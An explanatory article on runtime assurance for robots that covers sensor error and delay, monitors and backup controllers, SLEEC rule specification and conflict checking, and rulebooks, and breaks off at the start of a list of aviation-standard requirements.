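# Keeping robots within ethical and legal rules at run time when sensor data is noisy or late

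## What it means to hold a robot to its rules while it acts

Robots in hospitals, factories, airspace and on public roads have rules to follow, such as keeping clear of people, staying out of closed airspace, and not entering a patient's room without consent. Runtime assurance means keeping a robot within stated bounds while it operates, by checking its behaviour and intervening when needed. This is difficult because a robot has no direct access to the facts its rules mention. It relies on sensor readings, which contain errors and are already out of date by the time its motors respond.

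In this invented example, a hospital delivery robot moves at 1.0 m/s, brakes at 1.0 m/s² and starts to react 0.3 s after something happens. Its estimates of its own position and of where a person stands are each accurate to within 0.1 m. Rule A requires it to be able to stop before reaching a person. Rule B forbids it to enter a patient's room without consent, unless an alarm calls it there.

Unlike Rule B, Rule A can be converted into a minimum distance using these numbers. The robot travels 0.3 m before it starts to brake, and then v²/2a = 0.5 m while braking. Errors in the two position estimates can make the real gap up to 0.2 m shorter than the measured one. If the person stands still, the robot may therefore travel at full speed only while it measures at least 1.0 m of clear floor between them.

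### Where error and delay enter

A robot's software runs in a loop of sensing, estimating, deciding and acting. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in more detail. Perception interprets the sensor data, a stored state records what the robot has learned about itself and its surroundings, a planner proposes what to do, and motion control turns the proposal into motor commands. The motion changes the world, which changes the next readings. The planner is part of what engineers call the decision layer, the software that chooses what the robot does next. Motor control, the layer below, carries out that choice.

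Error can enter at any step. A sensor may miss someone behind a trolley, the stored state may still show a door as closed after a nurse has opened it, or the wheels may slip on a wet floor and the robot may stop later than planned. Delay also builds up throughout the loop. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, using a real robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They pointed the robot's camera at a screen showing a running time code while the joints swung gently back and forth, and compared the timestamps.

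| Stage | Mean delay |
|---|---|
| From the actual capture of the image to the camera's own timestamp | 17.7 ms |
| From that timestamp to the image's arrival in the computer | 32.8 ms |
| From the real joint positions to their arrival in the computer | 26.4 ms |
| Model computes the next movements | 61.6 ms |
| From command to physical motion | 15.3 ms |

The stages on the image's path take about 127 ms in total, not counting the time to prepare the data, send it over a network or wait in a queue. A robot moving at 1.0 m/s travels almost 13 cm in that time. Wu and colleagues cut the model's share to 22 ms, which still leaves about 88 ms. A faster model also doesn't correct the timing mismatch between the sensors. The image is about 50 ms old when it arrives and the joint reading is 26 ms old, so the software combines data from two different moments as if they were the same moment.

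Message handling adds further delay. In ROS 2, a common open-source framework for robot software, sensor data is converted, packed, queued and unpacked on its way to the algorithms. According to *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the slowest few per cent of messages matter as much as the average in safety-critical loops. A robot's response time therefore means the longest time from an event in the world to the start of the robot's reaction, which a table of averages like the one above can't show. Small programming choices can greatly change this time. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes two control programs for similar tasks, one of which started a robot motion and carried on while the other waited for the motion to finish. That choice determines whether the main program can keep reading its sensors while the robot moves.

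### Monitor, enforcer and fallback

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

The F-16 system has parts that recur in robots of every kind. A monitor observes the system and checks whether a rule holds. On the F-16, it predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a terrain map. An enforcer changes or blocks the action to keep the rule, here by overriding the pilot's controls. A fallback is the simpler behaviour that takes over when normal behaviour is no longer acceptable, in this case the roll and the pull-up. Some monitors only report. *Runtime Enforcement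 for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "enforcer" for a component that also intervenes.

A monitor has to look ahead, because a robot can be within a limit now and already be unable to avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a constraint from the smaller set of states in which the controller can keep satisfying it. This is why Rule A requires the robot to be able to stop before reaching a person, since a rule that only prohibited touching people would still be satisfied a centimetre before the collision.

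Intervening too readily also causes problems. Permissiveness is how much useful behaviour a safety mechanism still allows, and users notice when it allows too little. During the F-16 work, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

Hobbs and colleagues give the standard definitions of three terms used to discuss the evidence for such a system. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"). Validation determines whether it meets its users' needs ("Did we build the right system?"). Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system functions as intended. A proof that the delivery robot always stops within 0.8 m would be verification. Discovering on the ward that a robot stopped in a corridor blocks the way for beds would be validation,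 and the proof would not reveal that problem.

### Duties in advance and blame afterwards

Rules A and B are duties that people gave the robot before it set off. "Responsibility" covers these duties, but it also covers answering for harm once it has happened. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses: causing something, having tasks or duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. The duties of a role concern what is still to be done, while liability and blame concern what has already happened. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) gives the example of a student's duty to hand in an essay by the deadline, which is a duty of the first kind.

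Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have moral or legal duties or be liable or blameworthy. No legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot choose to act otherwise. A responsibility assigned to the robot is therefore a task, and the manufacturer and the hospital keep the underlying moral and legal duties.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility after an event depends on, and is limited by, the responsibility that somebody held beforehand. Assignments can go wrong when nobody holds a duty, two parties hold it, or nobody communicates it (*What's my role?*, 2024). If no staff member is assigned to record patients' consent, Rule B will fail, and it will be hard to say who was responsible. Blame then tends to fall on the person closest to the event. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that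 killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, where only the safety driver was held criminally liable despite well-documented engineering failures.

They also propose that a well-assigned duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the capabilities and support available, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. Whether a robot can achieve a duty depends partly on its sensors and timing, so a rule that demands more than its sensors and brakes can deliver is badly assigned, even if it is well intended.

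### Distances and meanings

Rule A concerns quantities that a robot can measure. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, a definition precise enough to have supported decades of mathematics. What they call semantic safety depends on what things mean. For example, a robot should not hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a space heater, and it cannot recognize either hazard from geometry alone. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives the example of a wet-floor sign, which a robot could steer around while still driving across the wet floor.

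Sinha and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judgements depend more on context, and harm appears longer after a rule is broken. Robotics has much less experience at that end. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that until recently the field's safety research focused mostly on avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot.

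Semantic rules can be mandatory. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) borrows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the fixed limits that law and safety impose, and soft ethics, the defensible choices that remain inside those limits. A rule about consent can be hard in this sense even though it depends entirely on meaning.

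Even people find consent hard to establish. The caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) said that acceptable use depends on informed consent, and they worried about how to obtain it from psychiatric patients. One thought that a relative would have to decide for a patient with dementia. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) finds no comprehensive account of what makes consent to an interaction with a robot valid. The delivery robot can check only a stand-in for consent, such as an entry in the patient's record, which may be out of date, or a spoken yes at the door, which may have come from a visitor.

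### Why checks before deployment fall short

A guarantee holds only in the places, weather, speeds and other operating conditions its makers intended it for. The makers can list those conditions for a machine that repeats one motion inside a cage. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots in less controlled settings can end up outside them, including through worn sensors, unforeseen surroundings and people who change how they behave around the machine. Learned behaviour makes this worse because nobody wrote down how the system should act in each situation, and Sinha and colleagues expect that no training process will ever cover every situation. Robots are also being given longer jobs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes measuring progress by how much work a robot can be trusted to do alone, which also means work with nobody there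 to catch a mistake.

Checking a robot in simulation can miss problems that appear on the real machine. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris, for which engineers had formalised 20 requirements. Some requirements appeared satisfied in simulation until tests on a physical testbed exposed the limits of the hardware. Monitors running alongside the system detected the faults that the engineers injected.

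Tsai and colleagues point out that a passed check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the rule, on the evidence available at one time. They imagine a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps its distance from the pitcher throughout and passes every collision check, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table.

That example also counts against runtime checks that look only for collisions. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred rules from camera images, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. They also assume that nothing can bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has the information, time and control to do something safe. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance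 should increase confidence in a system but cannot replace all confidence in its main controller. Checking while the robot acts narrows the gap that earlier checking leaves, but it relies on assumptions that also need testing.

### Two lines of work

One line of work, from aerospace and control engineering, lets a complicated controller run for as long as a simple, trusted one can still take over. Crenshaw (2008) describes the Simplex architecture, a version published in 2001 by the computer scientist Lui Sha, which switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The F-16 system comes from the same tradition. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to, and engineers used their choices to derive a margin of 1.5 seconds. A rescue that started later than that would not annoy an alert pilot. The system entered service in 2014.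 Hobbs and colleagues, writing in 2022, saw runtime assurance emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems, and they list uses in cars, spacecraft, walking robots and factory arms. Nearly all the rules in this line of work are physical limits.

The other line is machine ethics, which Autili and colleagues describe as a combination of computational logic and moral philosophy. Early work asked what kind of moral agent a machine could be and which ethical theory it should follow, but the theories disagreed, so it was hard to defend choosing just one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) draws on landmarks such as Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* and a 2016 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues on formally verifying a machine's ethical choices. By then the field also had its own enforcer, Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots.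 More recent work deals with concrete duties. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) consider a nurse robot that a patient asks for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and argue that it should decline the request and give its reason. De Sanctis and colleagues combine the two lines by wrapping an enforcer around a care robot for diabetes patients and giving the enforcer nine SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless". Rule B has the same form, and its alarm clause is a defeater, an "unless" that cancels or replaces the default duty.

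### What an assessor has to ask

Anyone who must approve the delivery robot, or build it, faces these questions in roughly the order of the work.

1. Do the written rules capture what the hospital means, and can software check them?
2. Where does the check sit, and can any command reach the motors without passing through it?
3. When duties conflict, as consent and an alarm do in Rule B, how does the enforcer settle which one applies?
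4. What is the longest response time, and does every decision allow for it?
5. How wrong can the estimates be, and what happens if the sensors miss a person altogether?
6. What is the fallback, and is it safe where the robot will use it? Stopping in a doorway during an evacuation may not be.
7. If a language or vision model writes the robot's plans, what checks the plans?
8. Which bounds has someone proved, and under what assumptions?
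9. How did the whole robot behave in tests, and who watches it once it is in use?

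## Writing a robot's responsibilities as rules a machine can check

Before software can check Rule B, the hospital has to settle what the wording leaves open: what counts as consent, which alarms override it, and how long the robot should wait at the door. Someone also has to find out whether the robot can sense any of these things.

### What the robot can do, and who holds each duty

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method that later work on SLEEC rules builds on. In its example of a robot that helps people dress, roboticists first list the robot's components and what each can do. Cameras estimate the user's pose, a smart watch detects falls, and a link to the home's automation system opens and closes the curtains. A rule about recognising emotions is useless on a robot that can't recognise them, although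 the exercise may show that the robot needs an ability it lacks. The choice of sensor also matters, because an infrared motion detector intrudes less on privacy than a camera doing the same job.

The next step is to divide the duties, because a robot can keep its rules only with help from the people around it. In the invented hospital example, Rule B could divide like this:

| Party | Duties under Rule B |
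|---|---|
| Robot | Check for consent before each entry, stay out without it, and go in when an alarm calls |
| Hospital, as operator | Record consent and its withdrawal promptly, decide which alarms count, and set the time limits |
| Maker | Supply the sensors and data links, state how wrong and how late their readings can be, and route every movement command through the check |

### From principle to rule

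The method of Townsend and colleagues has five stages, which lawyers, ethicists, carers, engineers and users work through together.

1. They choose the principles that matter where the robot will work. The starting list is the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, such as avoiding harm and keeping faith, and they add to it from law, professional codes and local culture.
2. They find a practical stand-in for each principle, such as consent for autonomy, link it to the robot's capabilities, and write preliminary rules.
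3. They look for concerns that each preliminary rule raises.
4. Where two principles conflict, they decide which one matters more in that setting.
5. They write the decision into the rule as a defeater, note which principles it helps or harms, and return to stage 3 with the new version.

Under one preliminary rule, the dressing robot opens the curtains when the user asks. This respects the user's autonomy, but it could expose somebody who is undressed. The group therefore adds a defeater under which the robot refuses and explains why if the user is undressed. On the next pass, they notice that a refusal could cause serious distress, so they add a second defeater under which the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed. This restores autonomy and protects the user's mental health, but sacrifices some privacy.

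The loop stops when another round would add no confidence. Townsend and colleagues present the process as a proof of concept and don't test whether two different groups would arrive at the same rules. They accept that some disagreements will remain, but claim that in those cases the process makes the disagreement visible and gives the resulting rule some legitimacy.

### The SLEEC language

Engineers then need a version of the rules with one exact meaning. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) define a small language for this purpose in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. They developed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A specification first declares events, measures and constants. Events happen at a moment, such as a request or an action by the robot. Measures hold values the robot can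 look up, such as a temperature or whether a person is nearby. Constants are settings whose values the maker can leave for the operator to fill in at deployment.

The rules themselves use a handful of keywords:

| Keyword | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| when … then | A trigger, with an optional condition, and the response it requires |
| not | A ban on an event |
| within | The deadline for a response, or the length of a ban |
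| otherwise | What to do if the deadline passes |
| unless | A defeater, with or without a replacement response |

One of their rules for a firefighting drone says that when the camera starts and a person is nearby, the drone must sound its alarm within two seconds, otherwise it must fly home. Rule B could look like this, with invented time limits:

```
def_start
  event EntryRequested
  event EnterRoom
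  measure consentMissing: boolean
  measure alarmInRoom: boolean
def_end
rule_start
  RuleB when EntryRequested and consentMissing
        then not EnterRoom within 60 seconds
        unless alarmInRoom then EnterRoom within 20 seconds
rule_end
```

Suppose the robot's planner requests entry at 14:00:00 and the patient has not consented. If there is no alarm, the robot must stay out until 14:01:00. If an alarm is active in the room, the defeater replaces the ban with a duty to be inside by 14:00:20. If consent had been on record, the rule would impose neither the ban nor the duty.

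Writing the rule out reveals two problems that were hard to see in the English sentence. First, the ban ends after 60 seconds, and the rule doesn't keep the robot out again until the planner makes another request. The maker therefore has to guarantee that a new request comes before every entry. Second, under the 2025 definition, the robot reads the measures in the defeaters only once, immediately after the trigger, so an alarm that starts at 14:00:10 comes too late to lift the ban.

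### Which defeater wins

When a rule has several defeaters, later ones take priority over earlier ones, so distress outweighs privacy in the curtains rule. But published definitions differ on what happens when a later condition holds and an earlier one doesn't.

In the 2025 semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last defeater whose condition holds wins, whatever the earlier conditions are. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, describe the priority in the same way in their prose. Their formula is stricter. Defeater *i* is active only if

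C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁

where each C is the condition of one defeater, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". (The last defeater has no ¬ term.) A later defeater therefore counts only if all the earlier conditions hold as well. The care-robot enforcer built by De Sanctis and colleagues uses this chained form.

For one of that robot's nine rules, this difference can determine whether the robot alerts a nurse. When a patient stops exercising during a training session, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. If a patient finishes every repetition and is then in pain, the robot alerts the nurse under the 2025 semantics, because the last condition holds.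 Under the chained form, it shows the next exercise, because the first condition is false.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the sequence so that the robot responds in proportion, and they leave severe physical problems to its ordinary mission software. But a nurse reading the rule in English could easily expect the other behaviour. The people who wrote a rule should see what it does for every combination of its conditions. A rule with three defeaters has only eight combinations.

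### Finding conflicts, redundancies and gaps

Rules that each seem sensible can be impossible to follow together. Suppose the hospital notices that Rule B ignores late alarms and adds Rule C: when AlarmRaised then EnterRoom within 20 seconds.

| Time | What happens | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The planner requests entry, with no consent and no alarm | Bans entry until 60 s | Not triggered |
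| 10 s | An alarm starts | Ban continues | Requires entry by 30 s |
| 30 s | The deadline arrives | Ban continues | Allows no further delay |

At 30 seconds the robot breaks Rule B if it enters and Rule C if it waits.

*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLEECVAL, a tool that looks for conflicts between rules. It translates each rule into a process, a mathematical description of which events may happen next, and represents each passing second as an event called "tock". The checker FDR4 then runs two rules side by side and searches for a deadlock, a state where no event can happen, not even another tock. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that led there. For a dressing robot, it found a conflict between a rule that required the robot to open the curtains within three seconds of a request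 and another that banned opening them if the user was undressed.

The repair depends on what the hospital meant. If an alarm should end a ban that is already in force, the engineers could split EnterRoom into EnterForDelivery and EnterForAlarm and apply the ban only to deliveries. SLEECVAL would then find no conflict, because it compares only rules that have an event in common. It doesn't interpret event names, so it can also miss a conflict between a rule that requires the robot to open a door and another that requires it to close the same door, if the rules share no event. De Sanctis and colleagues handle that case by manually adding a condition that the robot must never have both duties at once.

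SLEECVAL also reports redundant rules. A rule that dressing must finish adds nothing to one that it must finish within two minutes. The published examples are small:

| Robot | Rules | Conflicts | Redundancies | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | 9 | 4 | 2 | Under 30 s |
| Firefighting drone | 7 | 1 | 7 | Under 70 s |

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that comparing 100 to 200 rules would take no more than tens of minutes on a laptop.

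Comparing rules in pairs misses problems that need three rules to appear. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC that examines the whole set. It first compiles the defeaters away, turning each rule into plain logical conditions. Rule B becomes two statements:

- If there is a request, no consent and no alarm, then no entry for 60 seconds.
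- If there is a request, no consent and an alarm, then entry within 20 seconds.

The tool then uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events could satisfy a given combination of rules. It can also compare the rules with behaviour that people want or fear. In one example, a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and must leave within 15 minutes of the call. Neither rule looks wrong, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it cannot stay with the user for the half hour that stakeholders wanted.

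Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including care robots, a factory robot and self-driving cars. The rule sets had 15 to 39 rules each, for a total of 233.

| Problem | Meaning | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | 0 |
| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situations | 20 |
| Redundancy | Other rules already imply this one | 8 |
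| Over-restriction | The rules block something the system is meant to do | 2 |
| Gap | The rules allow something a stakeholder had listed as a concern | 38 |

The teams had already reviewed these rules by hand, which probably explains the zero in the first row. They missed the situational conflicts because each arose only in a narrow set of circumstances. Gaps were the most common problem. Across all types of problem, 60% of changes added a rule and 10% deleted one. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving vacuous conflicts first, then situational ones, and redundancies last, because conflicts affect which rules count as redundant.

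These results are good evidence that the tools find real mistakes, but weaker evidence about how many they miss. The people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the study, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. The search for situational conflicts covers only those where one duty directly blocks another. The tool can also be wrong. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) re-encoded the rules for a different solver, and the two gave different answers in some cases. The comparison exposed a few errors in the original translation, including one in how it handled duplicate names. A second independent checker is worth the extra work for rules that protect patients.

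### Traffic law in temporal logic

Engineers who formalise traffic law usually use temporal logic, which states a rule as a formula about a whole sequence of moments. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses a standard version with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" (F) and "henceforth" (G). The formula G ¬collision means that no collision ever happens.

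A simplified rule about following distance could read:

G (same lane ∧ other car ahead ∧ ¬recent cut-in → gap ≥ d)

In words, whenever another car is ahead in the same lane and has not just cut in, the gap must be at least d. A scheme such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can supply the value of d. In 2020, Maierhofer and colleagues formalised German motorway rules in this style, using a version of the logic with time limits on its operators. A phrase like "just cut in" must then become a number of seconds, which the law may not give.

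Traffic law suits temporal logic because much of it concerns positions, speeds and the order of events. Exceptions are harder to read, though, because each one adds a condition to the formula. The stakeholders who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues strongly preferred the "unless" form for rules with several exceptions. The team also judged that temporal logic would make it easy to check a robot's design against its rules, but not to check the rules against one another.

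### Rulebooks

Both approaches treat a rule as either kept or broken, which gives little guidance when the robot can't keep them all. Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2019, instead score how badly a planned movement would break each rule. The designers rank the rules, and the robot picks the plan that breaks the most important rule least. It compares plans on a lower-ranked rule only when they tie on the rules above it.

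Suppose staff are rushing an emergency bed down the corridor towards the delivery robot, which has three options. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Shortfall in distance to a person | Time blocking the bed | Distance into a room without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor | 0 m | 20 s | 0 m |
| Back into a patient's doorway | 0 m | 0 s | 1 m |
| Squeeze past a nurse | 0.2 m | 0 s | 0 m |

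If the ranking runs from left to right, the robot first rejects squeezing past the nurse, then blocking the bed, so it backs into the doorway. If the hospital ranks consent above clearing the way, the robot stays where it is. A SLEEC rule set with the same conflict would leave the robot with no permitted action.

Someone must justify how the rules are ranked. Under a strict order, blocking the bed for one second counts as worse than any intrusion into a patient's room, however long. Censi and colleagues let designers leave some rules unranked, but the robot may then have no basis for choosing between several plans. Sensor noise can also produce false violations. A one-centimetre error in the measured distance to a person could make the robot appear to break the top rule, which would outweigh any violations of lower rules. A rulebook for a real robot needs to ignore differences smaller than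 the robot's sensors can resolve.

### Can anyone list ethical judgements in advance?

Autili and colleagues argue that fixed rules rest on the false assumption that people's ethical expectations are stable, shared and foreseeable. In their example, how much an environmental monitoring drone is allowed to disturb wildlife could depend on the season, the place and what people nearby think. Reasonable people may also interpret the same written principle differently.

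Townsend and colleagues concede much of this. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could state a moral rule with all its exceptions, or learn such a rule if it existed. They reply that a rule with defeaters is only a default, which people can keep extending as they discover new cases.

That reply works while people are revising the rules, but it doesn't help a robot that meets an unlisted case while it is running. What happens then depends on how the system classifies cases that no rule covers. De Sanctis and colleagues count a situation as ethically acceptable when it triggers none of the rules, on the assumption that the rule set is complete. If the set is incomplete, the system will also count situations that the rules missed as acceptable. Feng and colleagues found 38 gaps in rules that experts had already reviewed, which suggests that incomplete rule sets are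 normal.

Autili and colleagues propose to keep law and safety as fixed limits and let the system work out the remaining trade-offs while it runs. Designers would specify how the robot learns and updates people's preferences and settles disagreements, rather than the preferences themselves. The drone would follow fixed aviation rules but negotiate the balance between data quality, privacy and disturbance to wildlife.

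The separation is sensible, and a hospital can use it now. Rules A and B belong among the fixed limits, while the choice of greeting or the best time to deliver laundry can adapt to each patient. The negotiation is much less developed. Autili and colleagues set out a research agenda, not a working system, and they note that existing methods for automated negotiation deal mostly with prices and resources. Somebody must also still use judgement to decide in advance which questions are open to negotiation.

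### What each condition has to name

All these forms assume that the robot knows whether a rule's conditions are true. The SLEEC language makes this assumption explicit by defining a measure as a question "whose answer is always immediately available". Getir Yaman and colleagues recognise that some answers are more certain than others. A thermometer measures temperature directly, while a robot may have to infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. But a measure in their language is a true-or-false value, a number or a step on a scale, with no record of its error or age. In 2023 the SLEECVAL team planned to add probabilities to represent uncertainty.

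Until a rule language can express this, the people writing the rules have to do it themselves. Each condition should name something a sensor or data link can report, together with how wrong the report may be and how old. De Sanctis and colleagues took a first step when they turned "the room is too warm" into a temperature of at least 26 °C. For the delivery robot, the list might look like this, again with invented values:

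| Condition | What the robot reads | How it can be wrong | Greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a person (Rule A) | Laser scanner | Off by 0.1 m, or misses the person | 0.1 s |
| Consent missing (Rule B) | Copy of the patient's record | Staff have not entered a withdrawal | 10 minutes |
| Alarm in the room (Rule B) | Message from the alarm system | Message lost, or names the wrong room | 2 s |

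Engineers can write some of this into the rule by adding a measure called recordAge, in seconds, and changing the trigger to "when EntryRequested and (consentMissing or recordAge > 600)". A robot that has lost its connection to the records then treats consent as missing once the record is more than ten minutes old, and stays out. Lost contact with the alarm system is harder to handle. If the robot receives no signal from it for more than two seconds, the robot could assume that there is no emergency and leave a patient without help, or assume that there is one and enter rooms where nobody wants it.

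## Placing the check: monitors, backup controllers and action filters

Rule A is about distance and speed, so software can test it on every motor command. Rule B is harder to test at that level, because software can't tell from wheel speeds whether the robot is delivering a meal or answering an alarm. Its check belongs higher up, where the planner proposes the EnterRoom action. Many systems need checks at several levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with checks at four levels, covering its stability, its steering between waypoints, its flight path and its choice of tasks.

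A check at any level takes the robot's current state and the planner's proposed command, and returns a command that complies with the rule. It should change the proposed command only when necessary to comply with the rule. Because the check treats the planner as a black box, engineers can retrain or replace the planner without verifying the check again.

There are three main designs. A Simplex system switches to a backup controller, a shield removes unsafe actions from the robot's choices, and a control barrier function changes an unsafe command as little as possible. The basic versions all assume that the robot's state information is correct and up to date. Versions that handle late or uncertain information have to be more cautious.

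### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches between an advanced controller, which nobody has proved safe, and a slower safe controller. The switch has to happen while the safe controller can still recover, so at full speed the delivery robot must switch before a person is closer than its 0.5 m braking distance.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, give an exact rule for when to switch. Their decision module runs once every Δ seconds. While the advanced controller is in charge, the module switches to the safe one if

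Reach(s, \*, 2Δ) ⊄ φ_safe

Here s is the current state and φ_safe is the set of safe states. Reach(s, \*, 2Δ) contains every state the robot could reach within 2Δ seconds, whatever commands it received. The module checks two periods ahead because one period may pass before the next check and another before the safe controller can act.

Suppose the delivery robot has a top speed of 1.0 m/s and its module runs every 0.1 s (an invented figure). The robot can travel 0.2 m in two periods, so the module must switch when a person is 0.7 m away. The two periods take 0.2 s, which is part of the 0.3 s response time that Rule A already allows for. If the module ran every 0.5 s, it would have to switch at 1.5 m.

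The safety proof says almost nothing about the advanced controller, except that its commands must come from a known range. It puts conditions on everything else:

- Both controllers must run at least once every Δ seconds.
- The safe controller must keep the robot inside φ_safe for as long as it is in charge.
- Control may return only from a smaller set, φ_safer, from which no command could take the robot out of φ_safe within 2Δ seconds.

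From any safe state, the safe controller must also bring the robot into φ_safer and hold it there for at least Δ seconds, so that the advanced controller eventually gets control back. A safe controller that only brakes can fail this condition. If it starts braking at the last possible moment, the robot stops right in front of the person, where any forward command would cause a collision, and it would have to back away before the planner could take over again.

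If control returns to the advanced controller too readily, the robot may switch rapidly between it and the backup, which engineers call chattering. The F-16 system avoids this by holding its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Desai and colleagues use widely separated thresholds for their drone's battery. The drone lands if b − c < L, where b is its remaining charge, c is the most it could use in 2Δ seconds, and L is the charge it needs to land from its maximum height. The advanced controller takes over again only when the charge is above 85%.

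The drone took 10 seconds to fly a course between four points with the advanced controller alone, but it could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds when it switched between the two. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

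The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In each case the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer did not run that controller soon enough. This broke the condition that both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent these crashes, but had not yet tried one. The test conditions were also easy, since the obstacles stood still, the drone had a map of them and there was no wind.

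Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, moved the framework to the Robot Operating System and simulated two small wheeled robots making deliveries. Their decision module combines three monitors:

| Monitor | What the robot does when it triggers |
|---|---|
| Collision | One robot waits for the other |
| Boundary of the permitted area | Skips to the next destination |
| Battery | Drives to its charging station |

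If several monitors trigger at once, the module follows an order the programmers set by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. A robot could therefore run out of power while waiting for another robot to pass. Hobbs and colleagues describe integrated systems that look for one manoeuvre to satisfy every limit, but these take much more time and money to develop. The ROS version also looks ahead by a number of waypoints instead of seconds, so the warning time depends on the distance between waypoints. Shivakumar and colleagues show that the design runs but give no failure counts.

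Engineers can compute the safe set in advance or have the robot test for safety as it moves. A precomputed set is quick to check, but for complicated robots it is often much smaller than it needs to be, or impossible to compute. A robot that tests as it moves simulates the backup manoeuvre for each command and accepts the command only if the manoeuvre would still end somewhere safe. This adapts to a changing scene, and engineers do not have to prove the backup controller safe in advance, but it takes more computing and becomes less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs. If the controller fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the robot follows the last one that passed the check.

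*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches, using several backup controllers on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1.0 m of its path. The check took 0.0281 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, almost 150 times as long. Both times fit within the robot's 50 ms control period, but a time budget based on the average would have been far too small for the worst case.

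### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, sets out a similar design for aircraft, mainly drones. ASTM is a standards organisation. Its design adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor uses it. The main requirements are:

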